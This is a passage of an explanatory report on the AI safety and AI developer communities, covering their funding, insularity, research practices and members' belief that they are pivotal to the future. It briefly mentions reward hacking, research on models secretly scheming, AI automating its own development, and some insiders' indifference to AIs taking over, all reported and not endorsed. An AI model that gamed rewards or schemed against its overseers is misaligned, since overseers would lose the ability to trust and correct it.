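# How AI safety and AI development communities see their own importance, and what this means for trust in their risk assessments

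## Which communities are meant, and how are they connected?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The AI safety community, which has grown up since about 2000, consists of overlapping groups of researchers, funders, forecasters and forum writers who work to prevent the most extreme harm, an existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI developers are the leaders and staff of the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of them also worry about such a catastrophe.

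People in both communities often believe that they are pivotal, meaning that their choices could make a large difference to the long-run future. Governments and the public get much of their information about AI risk from these people. They may understand the danger better than anyone else, but they may also overrate it, or overrate their own ability to manage it, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. To judge between these possibilities, we first need to know who they are, who pays them, and whether anyone outside checks their work.

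### The groups

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay, before the AI safety community existed, that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. This worry gained a following after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to enter the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Yudkowsky's readers call themselves rationalists because they try to notice and correct errors in their own thinking, and they gather on the web forum LessWrong.

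Effective altruism took shape separately, among young philosophers who asked how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career. Their early answers included malaria nets and deworming tablets. The movement came to give AI more weight because of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, and because of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The movement's main career-advice charity, 80,000 Hours (2025), has since turned its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It thinks companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030.

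Technical safety researchers turned the philosophers' worry into a research programme. Their central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as people intend. A much-cited 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People in this community often state a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but may still think that no other problem matters as much.

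The developers partly share their origins with the safety community. Dario Amodei, the lead author of the 2016 paper, later co-founded Anthropic and now runs it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the "doomer" writings that alarmed the safety community also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

A looser set of investors, engineers and writers want AI built faster. Some call themselves effective accelerationists, a jab at effective altruism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for this position in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Like the safety community, accelerationists expect AI to change nearly everything, but they see far less reason to fear it.

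AI ethics researchers object to the emphasis on extinction. They study harms that already occur, such as face recognition software that leads police to arrest the wrong person, and many of them think that talk of distant catastrophe draws money and attention away from these harms. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the safety movement's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics, through transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and related ideologies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up that argument and calls the community "dynamic, yet insular". An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, so this history does little to settle how dangerous AI is. The complaint about insularity is easier to test. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports a milder version of it, that ties to effective altruism and rationalism made the field ideologically uniform and shut out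 other voices. It adds that safety research has since broadened into governance and the safety of whole systems.

Even the border between safety and ethics is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, including a study of biased hiring software. They argue that people in the field do not use "safety" this way and tend to associate it with catastrophe.

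### Money, people and numbers

Federal funding agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field depend on donors who already fear advanced AI, and those donors very often have ties to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article on insularity. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. It probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money in AI safety. Worldwide, roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers decide where hundreds of millions of dollars a year go.

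People move between the same few organizations. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR's own founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. An outsider who wants a second opinion on a company's safety claims will therefore often get it from former colleagues of its staff. People who spoke to Transformer generally thought that everyone handles these ties in good faith, and they may well be right.

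The AI safety field is small for its influence. About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These totals come from adding up staff at listed organisations, largely from their websites, and they are rough, with both undercounts and overcounts. They leave out academics who do safety research under another name, and many Chinese groups. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the count listed 10. The count also credited a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but someone there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

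By late April 2026, nobody had published a reliable total for that year. But fellowship programmes were on course to graduate between 2,000 and 2,500 people during 2026, so the figure of 1,100 is probably well out of date. A looser estimate, covering everyone who works mainly on the biggest risks from advanced AI, is a few thousand.

### How the community reproduces itself

In a study begun in 2022 and published in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton tried to explain how such a small group came to shape public debate. Ahmed described their approach in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The team started with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange went bankrupt in 2022. They looked at who received the money and what those people read, and Ahmed interviewed members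 of the group about their work.

The study examines four sites where the community both wins converts and produces knowledge. The first is online, where people find forums such as LessWrong and career advice that also shapes how newcomers see themselves. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect, and its job board has sent readers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The second is forecasting, because people use estimates of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to go wrong to decide what to work on. The third is research papers, which supply the technical content and often circulate on forums without peer review. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on the community's questions.

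Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary of a talk on the work from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. Because members spread through companies, universities and policy bodies, their ideas reach people who have never heard of the community's forums.

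Their typical recruit is a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the career advice and ends up building language models at a company. This is a clear case of self-selection, in which people choose whether to join a group, so its views differ from those of everyone who considered joining. A student who finds the book silly leaves the group, never applies for a fellowship, and is not included in the field's surveys ten years later.

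The study is limited as evidence about trust. Its search started from the grants of one effective altruist billionaire, so it was bound to find effective altruist money. By the counts above, the field has nearly tripled since 2022, and the newcomers may be less alike. The study also has no comparison group outside the safety community, and many academic specialties have their own jargon, funders and friendships. Showing how a belief spreads also does not show that it is wrong. Ahmed is an open critic who thinks much of the work is overpaid for what it produces, and the study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had its own critical agenda. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the issue's editors believe a small set of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Still, Ahmed found most of the people she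 interviewed "very earnest", and agreed with a friend who expected things to get strange soon.

### Training and publishing outside the universities

Scientists in most fields train through a long doctorate, apply to public funders and submit papers to anonymous reviewers. The AI safety community has developed a substitute for each step. Fellowships of a few months replace much of the doctorate. The best known, MATS, pairs beginners with established mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's. Researchers publish by posting preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) or writing directly on LessWrong.

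Each community also has its own criteria for status, the esteem and deference a group gives a person. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits writers who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A paid job in alignment is not enough to be admitted, so a prolific poster can have higher status there than a professor.

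The main defence of these informal practices is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers of every kind now rely on preprints. Forum discussion is free to read, quick and often detailed. Familiarity also saves time in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, found it far easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers.

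Critics answer that safety researchers should engage with people they don't already know. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do, keep rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for that topic "misguided" and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is an insider, so the community's members evidently do argue with each other, but he is complaining that a few people's preferences steer a lot of the work.

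Another group of researchers suggested that work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, may be affected by motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour a conclusion one wants to reach. They argued that papers on scheming come mostly from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected AGI soon and who may read too much into odd behaviour. Motivated reasoning can also lead people to understate risks. An engineer with shares in an AI company, for example, might look for flaws in an alarming test result but accept a reassuring one without checking. Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits was much lower than the bar for discussing its downsides.

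There is a little data on outside checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers and one coder cannot establish much (the confidence interval for the share of papers citing independent checks extends to 28 per cent), but the pattern is what one would expect if researchers are candid but mostly read each other's work. Speed is a good reason to skip a conference, but a weaker reason to skip review by hostile readers, who could read the preprint the day it appears.

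### How separate are safety and ethics?

Ethics researchers ought to be natural critics of safety research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. About 45 per cent matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and under 10 per cent both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

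That number is less stark than it sounds, because some of the agreement is built in: an author's label comes from the keywords in that author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. Of these repeat authors, 51 per cent had matched terms from both fields. The differences from chance are more modest. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs connect, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled at random. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, against 53 per cent with shuffled labels, so the connection depends on a few people only slightly more than it would by chance.

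However, Roytburg and Miller left out everything outside the twelve conferences, including preprints and company reports. They therefore missed the forums and much of the non-profits' output, where members of the safety community are most likely to be talking mainly to each other. The separation among its core members could easily be wider than the study shows.

AI ethics and AI safety papers overlap more in subject matter than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares titles and abstracts from 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including work from 35 safety organisations and laboratories. The ethics papers focus on discrimination and injustice, while the safety papers focus on robustness, catastrophic risk and the inner workings of models. Concerns about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance appear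 in both. The two sets have also become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may simply be making all papers sound the same.

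## What do their members say about their own importance?

People in these communities make three claims about importance, and they often slide from one to another. They say that this time is pivotal, because choices made in the next few years could change the long-run future. They say that their group is pivotal, because those choices fall to its members. A few also say, or come close to saying, that they personally are pivotal.

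The claims get harder to defend as they narrow. If a single researcher's choices could change the long-run future, then the researcher's group and the time are pivotal too. But living in a pivotal time, or belonging to a pivotal group, doesn't make a person pivotal. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a few dozen people in Washington and Moscow could affect whether a nuclear war broke out, but most officials in both governments could not.

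Even the claim that the present is a pivotal time requires more than a great upheaval, because people's choices must also be able to change the outcome. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the year would be momentous but not pivotal. Many of the grandest statements about AI describe how much is about to change but leave open whether anyone can influence it.

### This time is pivotal

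Company leaders make this claim freely. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In December 2026, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

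Altman evidently doesn't mean the black-hole image literally. If he did, the present would be momentous but not pivotal, because it would be too late to turn back. But on the same podcast he called for limits on how fast and how far AI may go in improving itself, which only makes sense if people can still impose them. He also sometimes plays down the drama. In the 2025 essay he wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different "in the most important ways", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

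In a May 2026 Oxford lecture, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026). He predicts that by December 2028 AI systems will be able to design their own successors without help. Unlike Altman's slogans, his account includes choices for societies to make. For example, he expects computing power to be scarce for some years, so societies can decide whether to leave it to the market or reserve some for science. He thinks people who refuse to believe in AI progress will end up merely reacting to it, as governments did when they acted too late on COVID.

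Dario Amodei makes the strongest claim about the importance of the present. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", which humanity as a whole, not his company, must get through. He imagines the same story playing out on thousands of planets, with intelligent machines as each species' "hardest and final challenge". This comes close to the hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that people alive now are at the most influential time in history. But he allows that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects and that the dangers may never appear.

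### This group is pivotal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much smaller group in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays he published online in 2024. In the last chapter, "V. Parting Thoughts", he estimates that "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" realise what is coming. For the next few years, he writes, "the fate of the world rests on these people".

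Aschenbrenner is making two claims there, one about who understands advanced AI and one about who decides what happens with it. A few hundred people could foresee it correctly and still have no power over it, while presidents, generals and the makers of AI chips have a lot of power over it whether or not they foresee anything. He connects the two claims by arguing that adults grow up expecting a competent team to handle emergencies, and then discover that "it's usually just a few folks behind the scenes". His own forecast weakens this argument, because he expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, in an effort he calls The Project, and that would move many of the decisions to officials outside the few hundred.

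Fortune (2025) compares the essays to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner was certainly trying to persuade, and he flatters the reader to do it. He writes that the people holding things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies", so anyone who accepts the argument joins the few hundred. He went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund named after the essays, which gives him a financial interest in being believed. But he also mentions having bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, which suggests that he meant what he wrote.

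OpenAI makes its version of the group claim in its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A company can ensure that only if it has a great deal of influence over how AGI turns out. Yet in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) say that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, "not only" the companies building the most capable systems. This wording still leaves those companies a large part in shaping it.

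In October 2026 Altman told his staff about three ways to develop AI safely that the industry has discussed. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI models. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists the other two as a merger of the main AI laboratories and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Altman opposed the single-firm outcome and preferred the inspectorate, the only one of the three that would give people outside the companies the final word.

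Some observers agree that the group is pivotal. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of AI in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours that very few people shape the most advanced AI, which is why companies offer $100 million pay packages to poach them. She concludes that their idiosyncratic beliefs can settle large questions. Her examples are Vint Cerf and the other designers of the early internet, who wanted it to be open, and the investor Luke Nosek, who backed DeepMind when other investors thought the idea was crazy.

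The examples show that individual beliefs affected what happened, but they are weaker evidence that the long-run outcome would have been different without those beliefs. DeepMind might have found another backer a year later. Sun also chose the examples in hindsight, when investors whose odd convictions came to nothing had mostly been forgotten.

### I am pivotal

Few members of these communities say outright that they are important. Aschenbrenner writes that he probably knows, or is one introduction away from, everyone who could plausibly run The Project. He claims only to be close to the people who might make the decisions, but he adds that "the burdens of history are heavy" and that he would not have chosen them.

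Yudkowsky, who works outside the companies, made the bluntest statement in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay listing reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He remarked that after twenty-one years he was still the one writing such a list, and inferred that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". In context this is closer to despair than to boasting, because he also wrote that he had tried hard to find a replacement for himself and that a world likely to survive would have produced one. He was still claiming that one person's contribution is nearly irreplaceable, and his evidence is weak. Other capable people may not have written the list because they disagreed with it or had better uses for their time.

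Amodei writes that he is focused "day and night" on steering away from the bad outcomes, but he calls his essay a "possibly futile" attempt to wake people up. Clark sounds even less in control. He predicts that in April 2027 he will make massive changes to his career, mostly because of conversations with an AI system.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the belief in one's own importance as a hazard. In April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote about the "ring of power" dynamic around AI, which "makes people do crazy things" (quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). In Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts even those who want to use it for good. Altman's position clearly exposes him to the same temptation, so he was either being unusually candid about himself or warning about other people.

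### What researchers say in private

Statements like these are a poor guide to what most people in the field believe. The speakers are famous, and they are usually recruiting, raising money or lobbying. Sun points out that the AI companies aimed their messages at researchers and investors for their first five years. An executive who cared little about safety had good reason to sound worried, because the best researchers cared about it.

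Sun's own interviews avoid some of this. She described them to Qureshi, an 80,000 Hours host, on 4 June 2026. She spoke off the record, for an hour at a time, with friends, acquaintances and strangers who were researchers at the leading companies, and asked for their broad views on AI and how optimistic they were. She also asked what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old from a random American state who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected a painful transition, with few jobs left for that teenager.

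Sun then asked why they were building the technology, and whether it felt dissonant. She thinks the most common answer was hope that AI could end disease, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning work, which they thought would be worth some disruption. Many also believed that somebody would build AGI regardless, so they might as well take part and try to make it go better. The third motive was money. People feared that anyone without shares in an AI company would have no economic leverage once machines did most of the work, and they wanted a stake for themselves and their children. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley said that about half of her doctoral cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI companies.

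A smaller number held what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. They were indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, or preferred that AIs take over. One influential person told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun stresses that this is a niche position.

Only some of these motives require a belief in one's own importance. A researcher who wants to help cure diseases may think the work matters a lot, but one who wants shares while they can still get them need not. Someone who says "if I don't do it, they're going to do it" is denying that their own choice determines whether AGI gets built. In private, ordinary researchers seem to believe firmly that this is an important time, but to be much less sure of their own importance than the famous essays suggest.

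That reading is tentative, because Sun was not running a survey. She has not said how many people she spoke to, so "almost everyone" could mean nine out of ten or forty-five out of fifty. She interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for a related New York Times essay, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a post in her newsletter, jasmi.news, but that figure is for the essay, not the hour-long talks. Her subjects were people a San Francisco journalist could reach who were willing to talk. Secrecy probably made them franker, but it also means nobody else can check her summary. People are also unreliable about their own motives, and few would volunteer that they enjoy feeling important.

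For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The concern is that AI systems would build better AI systems, which would build better ones still. People inside the leading companies said they discussed this regularly and that their bosses encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one doctoral student said that raising the idea at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also noted that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which partly explains the gap between the two groups.

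Several of these researchers expected to become less important. Worries about losing relevance or employment came up in six of the 25 interviews. A professor predicted that companies will need far fewer researchers once AI can do the research: "You become irrelevant." Aschenbrenner also expects the few hundred to matter only until the AIs are running the world. If they are right, any influence these people have is concentrated in a few years, which would explain some of the urgency in how they talk.

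Field and colleagues opened each interview by asking what motivated the person's work, but they published no results on that question. No known survey of a representative sample of either community measures how important members think they or their group are. We can show that some prominent people believe they are pivotal and describe how they express it, but nobody knows whether 5 per cent or 60 per cent of the field shares this belief.

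### Members who reject the self-image

Some insiders think the talk of destiny is mistaken or harmful. Amodei warns against grandiosity and against prophecies of both doom and salvation. These warnings are hard to reconcile with his own essay, in which he compares the present to a scene about humanity's first contact with aliens and says that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". People who believe the underlying claim find it difficult to avoid a grand tone.

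A research scientist at a leading AI company gave Field et al. a more substantial objection. The scientist thought colleagues had an "all or nothing" view of self-improving AI, as if it would just start working one day, and saw the change as gradual and already visible. If so, there may be no single moment when a few people in one building decide everything, and governments, competitors and the public would have time to notice and respond.

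A start-up founder in the same study thought researchers were misjudging their employers. The founder said many researchers treat superintelligence as the main concern, while the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". In the founder's view, investors and customers constrain an AI company far more than its researchers' philosophies do. The professor quoted above, who comes from China, said that Chinese AI companies mostly just want to make money. The sense of historic mission may therefore come more from San Francisco than from the technology, though one professor's impression is weak evidence about a whole country's industry.

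### If AI is inevitable, how can its builders be decisive?

Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He says that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that its creation was probably inevitable once humans invented the transistor. Sun heard much the same from researchers. But if rivals would replace a company within months, the future doesn't seem to depend on that company.

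The two beliefs are compatible up to a point. A company's influence is the difference between the future with it and the future without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of human extinction is 10 per cent if Anthropic stays in the race and 11 per cent if it leaves. One percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so Anthropic's work would matter enormously. But a 10 per cent risk would remain if it stayed. AI could therefore be coming anyway, and a company's work could be among the most important in the world, without the fate of the world resting on that company.

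Amodei thinks that one percentage point would come from steering AI development. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thinks people can change the order in which companies build things, which applications they choose and how they release them. There is some evidence that a company can do this with its own products. Sun credits Amodei's personal beliefs for Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, although the market would reward it for selling to them. But if the worst danger comes from the least careful developer, a careful one also has to change what its rivals do. Anthropic has had less success with this. It lobbied hard for chip export controls and moderate regulation, but Amodei reported in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected both.

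Another answer is that AI is inevitable only as long as everyone acts alone. Clark thinks that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it together, but that commercial and national rivalry prevents this. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. Companies and governments could then change the pace of AI together, though no single company could do so alone. Amodei is more pessimistic. He expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI whatever the democracies agree, and hopes at most to gain a few years by denying them chips.

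Recent behaviour gives some support to both sides. According to Huxiu, Anthropic promised in October 2026 to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI research by mid-January 2027, which would be pointless if nobody could affect that speed. But in the same month Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. When each company keeps going because it expects the others to, the development they call "inevitable" is partly a result of their own decisions. They have more influence over the pace than the word suggests, although none of them can change it much alone.

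The companies would matter most if a small lead turned out to be decisive. Aschenbrenner insists that America must build superintelligence first, and a former company researcher told Field and colleagues that whoever automates AI research first could gain permanent control over AI's future. A lead of a few months could then be enough, even over rivals who were "nearly as fast". This depends on AI improving itself explosively, and the experts disagree about whether it will. Sixteen of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Three participants also doubted that a company could keep its lead, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries.

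For an individual researcher, "I can help make it go better" is only a good reason to join a company if the person who would otherwise have taken the job would do worse. Sun believes that most researchers who work on making models more capable already care about keeping them under control, partly because uncontrollable models are hard to sell. Many doctoral students want these jobs, so the replacement would probably be able and well-meaning too. The $100 million pay packages suggest that a few people are hard to replace, but they reflect what someone is worth to a company in a race, which may have little to do with making the race safer. Sun worries more about the jobs these people leave behind in independent journalism and policy work, which pay badly, attract fewer people, and can't be done credibly by anyone employed by an AI company. A researcher who wanted to be pivotal might have a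 better chance there.

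## How do people come to see themselves as pivotal, and what does status reward?

Few people start out believing that the future of humanity depends on them. Those who come to believe it have often read an argument that AI will change everything, taken career advice about where one more person would make the most difference, and joined a small field where people keep telling them they are needed. Each step can be reasonable, but the person can still end up with a belief that none of them supports.

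### From an argument to a career

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the best-known versions of the argument, which 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* summarises. The world economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution, which can't last, even though it feels normal. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, so in 10,000 years it would be about 10^86 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support many economies as large as today's. Either growth stops fairly soon, or we are at the start of a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. In both cases, people alive now live in a very strange period.

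Karnofsky was reluctant to accept this and described feeling an "odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance" about it. The argument shows that the present is unusual, but more is needed to show that it is pivotal.

The founders of 80,000 Hours describe a similar path in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. They started with global poverty in 2009, then moved to factory farming, future generations and finally AI, asking at each stage whether there might be an even bigger and more neglected problem. They now think that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by over 100 times.

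Anyone who searches this way will tend to pick causes whose estimates are too high, because an error that inflates a cause's estimate also moves it up the list. In a small example from the guide, the data on health treatments that first impressed the founders included mistakes that overstated the best result. The top treatments stayed at the top after correction, but those estimates were based on randomised trials, which nobody can run for preventing extinction.

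The charity's ranking method has three parts, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines so that they multiply together. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled their effort. Neglectedness is higher when fewer people already work on it. Roughly:

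good done by one more person = value of solving the problem × fraction solved by doubling the effort ÷ number of people already working on it

Suppose AI poses a 10 per cent risk of extinction, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove a tenth of the risk. The second thousand people would then cut the risk by one percentage point, an average of 0.001 percentage points per person. The framework's conversion table gives the same figure for a problem with a very high score. But 80,000 Hours calls such figures "extremely approximate" and recommends using the scores only to compare problems.

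This calculation depends heavily on the field's small size. Under the framework, neglect is a good sign only if other people are staying away for bad reasons. If able scientists had looked at AI risk and found nothing useful to do, the field would also be small, and a newcomer would add very little. Solvability is supposed to account for this, but it is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. *against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the movement for valuing neglect with "very little justification".

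Qureshi (2026) makes the current case for working on AI risk in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. She argues that each extra person can make a bigger difference because the field is small. A few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI, while a single conservation charity employs 3,000 to 4,000 and the World Health Organization more than 8,000. She says it would be arrogant to claim certainty about the world's most pressing problems, and she doesn't want every reader to drop what they are doing. But she tells anyone who finds a suitable role in AI risk that taking it is very likely the best thing they could do, judged by expected impact.

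### What is one person's share?

If the 1,100 people in the September 2025 count together cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, each person's equal share would be a reduction of 1 in 110,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is roughly 73,000 present lives saved per person in expectation, and very few careers come close to that.

Each person's share depends on the headcount, and newer estimates of it differ. In its latest guide, 80,000 Hours puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, which barely changes the result. Qureshi's "few thousand" covers more kinds of risk. If it means 3,000, each person's share falls to 1 in 300,000, or about 27,000 lives. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* notes that not all of those thousands work on the risk of AI seeking power, so someone who counts only those who do can claim a larger share. This fits a warning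 in the framework that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

An older 80,000 Hours essay, *The case for reducing existential risks*, put the number of people working full time on technical safety at only about 20. If they had together cut the risk by one percentage point, each person's share would have been 1 in 2,000, or 4 million lives, though it is much less plausible that so few people could have achieved that. Still, someone who joined then had better grounds for feeling important than someone who joins now, and some senior members may have formed their self-image in those years.

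The one percentage point is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. If the field's effect were a hundred times smaller, an equal share would still be about 730 lives. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that a $3,000 donation to a good global health charity saves a child's life, so someone who gave that much every year for 40 years would save about 40 children.

This conclusion doesn't depend on valuing people who aren't born yet. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum essay, counts only people alive at the time of writing, who would lose an average of 32.5 years each if everyone died tomorrow. It assumes that a project costing $1 billion a year would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. Each year's spending would save about 330,000 years of life, at roughly $3,000 per year of life. Britain's National Health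 Service will pay more than $30,000 for a year of healthy life. The project's effectiveness is a guess too, but the project could be several times less effective and still compare well.

A more serious problem is that the field's effect could be negative. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects make things worse, and the movement's early warnings helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. If the field has raised the risk overall, then the 73,000 lives attributed to the average member are lives lost rather than saved.

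Even on the favourable assumptions, this person can reasonably think that their work matters, but not that the outcome depends on them. With a share of 1 in 110,000, humanity survives or dies regardless of what they do in about 99.999 per cent of cases. Their chance of making the difference is still high by the standards of ordinary politics, where sensible voters don't think that the election depends on them. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimates that the average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

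Shares aren't equal. According to the 80,000 Hours framework, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. But even someone with 100 times the equal share would have only a 1 in 1,100 chance of affecting the outcome.

The best objection to this way of assigning credit is that some work needs every member of a team. If ten people are each essential to a discovery that saves the world, each can truthfully say that the work would have failed without them. But their funders and the people who built their computers can say the same, so being essential doesn't single anyone out.

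People can slide from the modest claim to the grand one without noticing, often when they change units. "A 1 in 110,000 chance" and "73,000 lives" describe the same thing, but the second sounds like an achievement, as if 73,000 identifiable people would otherwise be dead. It also happens when a sceptic calls AI safety a long shot and a member replies that catastrophe is quite likely. That reply misses the objection, because a 50 per cent risk of extinction makes the problem urgent but doesn't make any particular person good at reducing it.

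The wording of career advice can have the same effect. The older 80,000 Hours essay says that safeguarding the future "could be the most important thing you can do with your life". This compares the options open to one reader, but a 21-year-old could easily take it as comparing them with everyone else.

### Entry and encouragement

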